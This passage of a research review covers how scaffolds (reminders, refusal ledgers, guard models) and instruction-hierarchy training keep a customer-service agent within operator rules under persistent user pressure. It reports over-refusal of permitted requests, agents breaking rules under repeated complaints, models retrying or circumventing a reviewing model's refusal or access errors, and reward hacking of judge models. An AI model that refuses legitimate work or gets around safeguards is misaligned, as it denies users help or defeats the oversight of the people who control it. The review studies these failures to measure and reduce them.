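The reminder experiment by Nakash and colleagues can't show how often reminders cause wrong refusals, because they filtered out legitimate requests. The other reminder studies don't show this either, since they tested role-playing and writing tasks or gave no figures. Wrong refusals are worth measuring because Han's protective warning cut the use of a harmless tool by more than 40%.

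In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built 1,070 test cases from company-style rules, such as a $500 limit on transfers. Half complied with the rules, and half broke them through a tool the agent was allowed to use. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent, with and without the policy in its prompt. Separately, guard models judged tool calls proposed by an agent that had not seen the policy. The table shows the results in percent.

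| What applied the policy | Forbidden cases that got through | Permitted cases refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| The agent, with the policy in its prompt | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna as guard | 16.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.5 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4 as guard | 15.0 | 28.4 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a specialised guard | 32.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained as a guard for these rules | 8.2 | 7.5 |

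(PolicyGuard-4B is a different system from the PolicyGuard of Kang and colleagues.)

Simply giving the agent the policy made it refuse almost 9% of permitted requests. Stricter enforcement doesn't necessarily mean more wrong refusals, since the Haiku guard enforced the policy better than the GPT-6 Luna guard and wrongly refused fewer requests. An airline that adds a guard to an agent that already has the policy may get the wrong refusals of both. If the agent and the Haiku guard made errors independently, together they would refuse 1 − 0.912 × 0.948, or about 14%, of permitted requests. The figure would be lower if both tend to misjudge the same requests.

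Half of the requests in this test were forbidden, but most airline customers ask for something the rules allow. If 300 of 10,000 requests were forbidden, an agent with these error rates would let 44 of them through and wrongly refuse 853 of the other 9,700. The figure of 853 is probably too high, because every permitted request in the test involved an action that the rules govern, and an agent is less likely to refuse a question about baggage.

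### Why guards block permitted requests

Some guards refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Membrane* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts written this way, and two widely used guards, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, refused about three quarters of those in one collection. Adding a memory of contrasting safe and unsafe cases to the paper's own system cut false refusals by more than 40%, and the system still blocked about as many harmful prompts. A refusal ledger might also benefit from examples of similar requests that the airline allows.

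Other guards lack the information that shows a request is legitimate. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs with false alarms. In 15, the user had authorised a recipient in ordinary text, but the guard's list of approved recipients did not take that text into account. Three more came from a limit of three identical requests, which one agent exceeded by rereading a list of labels while adding to it. A limit on repeated refund requests could cause the same kind of false alarm if it counts a customer's question about whether the flight is still operating as another request.

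A guard may also stop actions it can't assess. On one benchmark, 13% of the calls that *LEANGUARD* (2026) stopped used tools whose effects it could not model, such as general shell commands. Coded checks avoid these errors when the rule and the data are clear. The checks in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) rejected no legitimate action in 1,000 simulated trials. The paper attributes this to a sharp boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and predicts false rejections in real use.

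A guard does less harm if it can trigger a further check instead of blocking a call. In tests by Shang and colleagues, the untrained version of Qwen3-14B, with one prompt, flagged 97% of forbidden calls and 7% of permitted ones. It blocked only the most serious cases, so it stopped 4% of permitted calls but let 20% of forbidden ones through. The airline could treat these flags like ledger matches and check the booking again.

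### How many wrong refusals are too many

Let p be the share of conversations in which the customer wants something forbidden, a the reduction in attack success, and w the cost of an improper refund. Let r be the increase in the wrong-refusal rate and c the cost of one wrong refusal. Leaving tokens aside, the scaffold is worth having only if

p × a × w > (1 − p) × r × c

With p = 3% and the 16-point reduction from fragments in the IBM experiment, the two sides are equal at r = 0.5 percentage points if both mistakes cost the same. If a wrong refusal costs a tenth as much as an improper refund, they are equal at r = 5 points.

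A small test can't detect a half-point increase in the wrong-refusal rate. If an agent refuses none of n permitted requests, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n. The airline would need around 600 conversations with permitted requests and no wrong refusals to rule out a rate above 0.5%.

The table below gives the overhead for the 30-turn conversation, assuming one model call per turn, a first refusal at turn 3 and a ledger entry of 100 tokens.

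| Scaffold | Added tokens | Added model calls | Were wrong refusals measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reminder every turn, transient | 75,000 | None | No; Nakash and colleagues tested only forbidden requests |
| Full reminder every fifth turn, transient | 15,000 | None | No |
| Fragments every turn | 4,500, plus at least 75,000 for the extractor | 30, or none if prepared in advance | No; same test as the full reminder |
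| Full reminder every turn, kept | 1,162,500 | None | No |
| Refusal ledger | 2,700, plus the text that other models read | Up to 30 to record refusals and 27 to match requests | No; only false flags by similar monitors |
| Pinning after compaction | 47 per later call in Chen's test | None, or one per customer message to find rules | Yes; agents completed 99% of permitted actions |
| Dialogue rail | Hundreds per message | Up to two per message | No; tests counted correct next steps |
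| Withholding tools until the customer confirms | Few or none | None | Partly; Sikaroudi counted failed tasks and transfers |
| Guard model on tool calls | At least 2,500 per check | One per proposed call | Yes; Shang and colleagues found 3% to 28% |
| Handoff to an employee | None, but it takes staff time | None | Partly; Sikaroudi's test revealed needless transfers |

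## Whether scaffolds can replace training

An operator pays for a scaffold in every conversation, whereas a supplier can train a model once to keep to its instructions. The airline could drop most of its reminders and records if training worked well enough, or use almost any model if the scaffolds did.

The argument for scaffolds is that an operator controls a model's context but may not control its training. An airline that rents a closed model can't redo the supplier's training, and no supplier teaches a model the terms of one airline's promotional fares, so the model can get those terms only from its context. An airline that trained its fare rules into its own model would have to retrain it whenever the rules changed, which may be every week.

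The argument for training is that a reminder works only if the model gives it more weight than the customer's story, and the model learns that weighting in training. In the IBM experiment, telling models to rank the policy above the user barely helped when they hadn't been trained to do so. A customer can also keep trying until the model ignores a reminder.

### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

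Researchers at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 as a ranking of roles that a model should learn in training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the current ranking precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i. Starting with the system role and moving down through developer, user and tool,

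Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they don't

Suppose the airline's policy allows only replies that refuse the refund. If the customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model should refuse in Spanish, since the policy allows that. It should ignore a demand for the refund, because no allowed reply can satisfy it. The definition doesn't depend on the turn number, so the model should treat a fifth demand the same way as the first.

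Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking in four steps:

1. A language model writes a task with a high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks replies. It leaves a gap for the user's message.
2. An attacker model fills the gap. It tries a message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether the reply broke the rule, and revises the message within a fixed number of attempts.
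3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and the program grades each answer.
4. The training software adjusts the weights to make the passing answers more likely.

The attacks get harder during training because the attacker trains against an improving model. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. In a set of multi-turn conversations where users tried to override a developer's instructions, robustness rose from 83% to 95%.

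The training made the model somewhat worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against an older model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and its user-preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The loss would have been larger if the training hadn't included tasks in which a request looks forbidden but isn't. When the researchers left those tasks out, robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related requests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

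Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about conflicts between system and user instructions before answering. They took about 7,200 tasks with checkable rules, such as writing only in lowercase, and had a model rewrite half of the user requests to clash with the rule. All the tasks were single exchanges, but the effect carried over to longer conversations. Qwen3-8B scored 40.6% on multi-turn conflicts when prompted to put the system's instructions first, and 84.5% with the same prompt after training.

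This method reduced helpfulness only slightly when the model reasoned during training. Qwen3-14B answered 98.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests before training and 96.4% afterwards. A version trained without the reasoning step answered only 12.8%, apparently because it had learned to refuse almost everything.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, build the trade-off into the training itself. Their method makes the model as useful to the user as possible, on condition that its average score for obeying the system prompt reaches a target τ. A weight λ sets how much obedience counts:

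λ(t+1) = max(0, λ(t) − η × (average obedience score − τ))

λ, which sets how much weight training puts on obedience, rises when obedience falls below the target and shrinks when obedience exceeds it. With a target of 0.7, Llama 3.2 3B's obedience on conflicting instructions rose from 0.61 to 0.70, and its usefulness rose from 0.35 to 0.56. A version trained for obedience alone reached 0.85, but its usefulness fell to 0.21. An airline would need a much higher target for refunds, and even then the method controls only average obedience, so a model that meets the target can still include some serious failures.

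### Training against users who persist

A model's resistance to single requests is a poor predictor of its resistance to a planned conversation. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested models on custom policies of the kind an operator might write. GPT-4o broke 0.2% of them in single exchanges and 0.1% in simple multi-turn conversations, but 25.1% when an attacking model planned the conversation and had five strategies to try. Qwen3-8B broke 84.4% under the same attack. OpenAI's models, which had received hierarchy training, did better than most of the others, but they also differ in many other ways.

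Developers can train models directly on such conversations by generating dialogues in which a user works towards a harmful goal over several turns, labelling them, and rewarding safe replies. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that this kind of training cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 28.1% on a model that reads text and images. The trained model was also the most helpful of the versions compared, although the tests showed signs of over-refusal. TRACE, the model that Miah and colleagues trained to look for manipulation, improved more and lost little helpfulness.

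The reward is a weak point of training. *ShallowDefend* (2026) notes that when a second model judges which replies are safe, its mistakes carry over into the training, and the trained model can learn to write replies that the judge rates as safe even when they aren't. The paper's method avoids a judge by comparing the model's decision with a known label for the conversation. However, its tests replay scripted attacks, while a real customer may change the story after each refusal. Xue and colleagues found that refusal training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

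### Rewarding whole conversations

Reinforcement learning can also reward the outcome of an entire conversation, which comes closest to training against erosion itself. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The agent holds a group of complete conversations with a simulated user, whose own weights stay fixed. A program scores each conversation and compares it with the others in the group:

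Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for conversation i, and μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. Suppose the airline agent refuses the refund in three of four conversations (reward 1) and grants it in the fourth (reward 0). The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each conversation with a refusal gets +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Training makes the agent's words in the first three conversations more likely and those in the fourth less likely, and leaves the customer's words out of the calculation.

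If the agent gives in every time, all four rewards are equal and it learns nothing. This is especially likely in long conversations early in training, so *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) starts with short ones and lengthens them. Another remedy is to score every turn. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge model to rate each reply for consistency with the assigned character, and reports less inconsistency than with prompting or ordinary fine-tuning.

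*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) applies the approach to customer service. Its reward combines the customer's final satisfaction, how well each turn followed the company's principles, and a penalty for expensive actions such as compensation. An agent rewarded for satisfaction alone would learn to give refunds freely. The penalty discourages this, but it applies equally to refunds the customer is entitled to, because they cost the airline the same. Training for outcomes can also make agents hasty. *ICPO* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning led models to answer ambiguous requests confidently when they should have asked what the user meant.

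### What suppliers report about current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes multi-turn tests in which attackers adapt to the model's answers. If an attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all n. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers not used in its training. It also resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override system or developer instructions. That figure may not apply to the airline's hardest customers, because someone who falsely claims to have insurance is lying about the facts rather than trying to override the policy.

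OpenAI also tested what its models do when a second model that reviews risky commands refuses one. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning in the work environment, such as an access error, Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. No user pressed the models in these runs, so the results measure the models' own persistence.

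### "Intent Drift at SME Scale"

The strongest recent claim for scaffolds is the subtitle of Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), "Deployment Practice, Not Model Capability, Determines Agentic Compliance". Voroshilov simulated a small asset manager in Hong Kong whose agent had to email quarterly results to clients. The agent was allowed to email only current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing, and only 14 of the 415 contacts met all three conditions. A simulated manager then complained six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to relax a condition.

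One version of the system prompt stated the conditions, and the other said only that the agent helped with client communications and reporting. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs with the conditions and in 13 of 15 without them. In the worst run, it emailed 220 people. The abstract reports 2 of 15 rather than 4 of 15, but that figure comes from a version of the test with three complaints instead of six. Even at 4 of 15, the difference is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.003).

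The data support half of the title. Writing down the rules made a large difference, but the experiment barely varied the model. Every full set of runs used the same DeepSeek model. GPT-4o had two runs, both with the vague prompt and both cut off at 40 steps. A stronger model might have asked for the conditions instead of guessing, and a weaker one might have broken them even when they were written down. To compare the effects of the prompt and the model, Voroshilov would have needed to test several models with both prompts.

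The vague prompt also tests how an agent behaves without a clear rule, rather than erosion. It is like an airline agent that never received the refund policy, whereas the agent in the running example has the policy and gives in anyway. The 4 runs in 15 are closer to that example, and they show that stating a rule once did not always stop the agent from giving in to repeated pressure.

Voroshilov then added controls, including a restatement of the authorised task at every turn and a check on each email before it was sent. With both, no run reached an ineligible person, and the check never blocked anything. This suggests that restating the task helped, although the difference between 4 runs in 15 and none could be chance (p = 0.10). With the check but no restated task, the agent attempted between 2 and 12 forbidden emails per run. The check blocked all of them, but two runs reached no one,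 not even the eligible clients. Voroshilov developed these controls and discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

### Experiments that combine the two

A scaffold should help a trained model less than an untrained one if scaffolds and training can replace each other, and at least as much if each does something the other can't. Testing this requires comparing trained and untrained models, each with and without the scaffold.

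A few studies come close to testing this, but most varied the instructions in the prompt rather than a scaffold that acts during a long conversation. The table shows failure rates in percent. The two models in the last row, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, differ in much more than their training in obedience.

| Study and test | Added text | Untrained or older, without | Untrained or older, with | Trained or newer, without | Trained or newer, with |
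|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, jailbreaks | Safety rules | 48.5 | 30.6 | 42.3 | 22.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues, conflicting instructions | Hint to put the system first | 65.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, prompt attacks | Hint to put the system first | 56.2 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 32.6 |
| OpenAI, workplace tasks | Policy on when to ask for approval | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

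The results are mixed. Safety rules lowered the failure rate by about 18 points for the untrained model and 20 for the trained one, so neither replaced the other. After training, the hint's effect shrank from 12 points to 3 on conflicting instructions but grew from 7 points to 20 on prompt attacks. The approval policy helped Sol a great deal and Astra hardly at all, but Sol with the policy still failed more often than Astra without it.

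Guo and colleagues tested several safeguards, including an actual reminder, the "sandwich defence", which repeats the higher-priority instruction after the user's message. Before training, this reminder made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After training, the safeguards as a group added little robustness, with a larger loss of capability, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. This is the best evidence that training can make a reminder unnecessary. But most of these tests were short, so the original rule was still close to the model's reply.

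Human attackers gave a more favourable result for combining the two. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to break the models' rules and let them keep refining their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the untrained model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when a second model also checked the trained model's replies. With about 265 tasks in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the monitor's extra benefit is

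0.117 − 0.071 ± 1.96 × √(0.117 × 0.883/265 + 0.071 × 0.929/268) = 0.046 ± 0.049

so the benefit may be anything from nothing to about 10 points. The experiment also lacked a group with the untrained model and the monitor, which would have shown how far a monitor alone could go.

### Obedience from training, rules from the scaffold

A middle position divides the work: training makes a model obey whatever rules its operator sets, and the scaffold puts the particular rule in front of it when it has to decide. Let v be the chance that the model takes the rule into account at that moment, o the chance that it then obeys, and u the chance that it happens to act correctly otherwise. Then

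adherence = v × o + (1 − v) × u

A scaffold raises v and training raises o. If u is 0.3, an agent with v = 0.6 and o = 0.7 adheres 54% of the time. Raising v to 0.95 gives 68%, raising o to 0.95 gives 69%, and doing both gives 92%. On these assumptions, a scaffold helps a better-trained model more, because the gain in adherence is the increase in v multiplied by o − u.

With the same safety rules in the system prompt, training reduced GPT-5-Mini's unsafe replies from 6.6% to 0.7%, so it made the model better at using rules it was given. Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on conflicts between user requests and OpenAI's published rules for its models. Adding a policy and the hint raised compliance from 74.3% to 86.6%, and training the model as well raised it to 89.7%. In *Governance Decay*'s compaction experiment, losing a company rule did far more damage than losing a general norm, which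 models had probably learned in training.

The formula also explains why the hint did little for the trained model on conflicting instructions. The hint gives only the general advice to put the system first, which the model had already learned in training, and adds no particular rule.

Other results fit less well. On prompt attacks, the same general hint helped the trained model more than the untrained one. Astra gained little from the approval policy even though the policy contains specific rules, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it to be careful in those situations, which would mean a high u in the formula. That training would not help it follow an airline's fare rules. In Gamage's study, one model's compliance with prohibitions did not decline over 25 turns, so v may stay high for some models without any reminder.

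Training can also leave problems that only better policy wording fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using loopholes in an airline's policy once the policy ruled out indirect routes. But text scaffolds can't fully correct a model that misjudges who is speaking. Edelman and colleagues showed that training can fix one version of that weakness and leave another.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested models with and without hierarchy training, each with and without reminders or a refusal ledger, while a customer kept pressing for an exception to a company's rule. The nearest comparison comes from two studies that used the same 20 airline tasks. GPT-5.4 with no defence gave in to the strategic attacker less often than GPT-4o with the best reminder (20.0% against 36.2%), and the PolicyGuide scaffold lowered GPT-5.4's rate further. But the studies may have used different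 attacking models, and GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o in many ways besides following rules.

Comparing percentages from different papers can't show whether scaffolds can replace training. Relevant fragments lowered the attack success rate by 16 points in the IBM experiment, and training lowered it by 24 points in the test with paid attackers, but the two studies had different models, rules, attackers and starting rates.

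A direct test would take one open-weight model, train a copy of it on the instruction hierarchy, and run both versions through the same airline conversations with and without a scaffold. It would also include customers who are entitled to refunds, since both training and scaffolds can cause wrong refusals. The test would have to be large. With 80 conversations in each of the four groups, as in the IBM experiment, the margin of error for the difference between the scaffold's two effects could reach

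1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 80) = 0.22

or 22 percentage points. With 1,000 conversations per group it would be about 6.
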